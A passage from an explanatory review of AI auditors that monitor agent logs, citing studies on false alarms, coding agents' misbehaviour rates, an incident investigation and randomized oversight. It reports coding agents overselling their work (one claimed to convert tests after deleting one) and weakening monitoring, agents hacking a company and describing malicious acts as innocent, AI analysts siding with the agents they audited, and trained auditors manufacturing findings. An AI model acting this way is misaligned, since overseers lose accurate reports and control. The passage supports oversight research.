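Trying to catch every case takes much more work. Someone would have to read all 5,930 flagged runs, which would take nearly 3,000 hours at half an hour each, and the auditor would still have missed 20 bad runs among the 94,070 it passed. Based on their own results, Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but they don't think the models they tested are a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

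The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may not behave as it would in real work. Logs of real work largely avoid this problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used model judges to estimate how often coding agents misbehave in 8,600 real sessions. About 5,000 came from a public dataset called SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study.

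The judges looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means making the work sound more complete or certain than it is. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. Monitor evasion means weakening the monitoring or review of the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code into a live product.

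| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate would be a poor tool for measuring rates this low. Zhang had a model draft detailed rules for each behaviour from a description and annotated examples, then revised them by hand, particularly to avoid false alarms in severe cases. This seems to have worked on Transluce's sessions, where the judges flagged almost nothing, so their false-alarm rate there must have been well under 1%. The rate could be higher on SWE-chat, whose sessions come from different users and projects. The results also don't show how many severe cases the judges missed.

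### Analysts that adopted the agent's viewpoint

All these auditors answered a narrow question about each log. After a real incident, investigators often don't know what they are looking for. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

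These AI analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and they often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check this work by hand but had to take much of it on trust.

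The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had done something plainly malicious and described it as innocent, but the analyst's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the episode, it replied that the summary might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, partly because other agents in the attack had approved it. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

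This kind of error is worse than a random one because it doesn't average out. If an auditor tends to accept an agent's account, it will miss misbehaviour most often when the agent has a good excuse. Wijk and colleagues worry that this tendency made their report too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. They also couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied to them, since GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models involved in the incident. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

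Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the analysts were about as capable as the agents in the incident, so a capability gap doesn't explain these failures. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human had enough time, and they say they could not have done the investigation without AI help. Better prompts improved the analysts' work somewhat.

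### Training auditors to be less credulous, or less alarmist

Training could make auditors more suspicious, but it can easily make them too suspicious. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors that question a model directly instead of reading its old logs. They first tried rewarding an auditor for concerning findings, and then for identifying a behaviour they had planted in the model. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Agents in training can learn to please their graders in the same way.

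Comparing two investigations of the same model gave a more reliable reward. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low, and these made up half the training in the best version. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on the study's overall measure of auditing. Auditors that read logs might benefit from a similar mixture, since nearly all the logs they see in practice are harmless.

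### Auditing a few runs at random

An auditor might improve agents' behaviour without reading every run. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) apply the economics of law enforcement, in which a large penalty can make up for a small chance of getting caught. A developer can set penalties in an agent's training that are much larger than those a court could impose on a person. In the paper's model, rare audits can then deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance which runs the auditor will read.

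If only one flag in six is right, most penalties would fall on agents that had done nothing wrong, unless a person confirmed each flag first. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. Fewer flags could therefore mean that agents are misbehaving less or that they are hiding it better.
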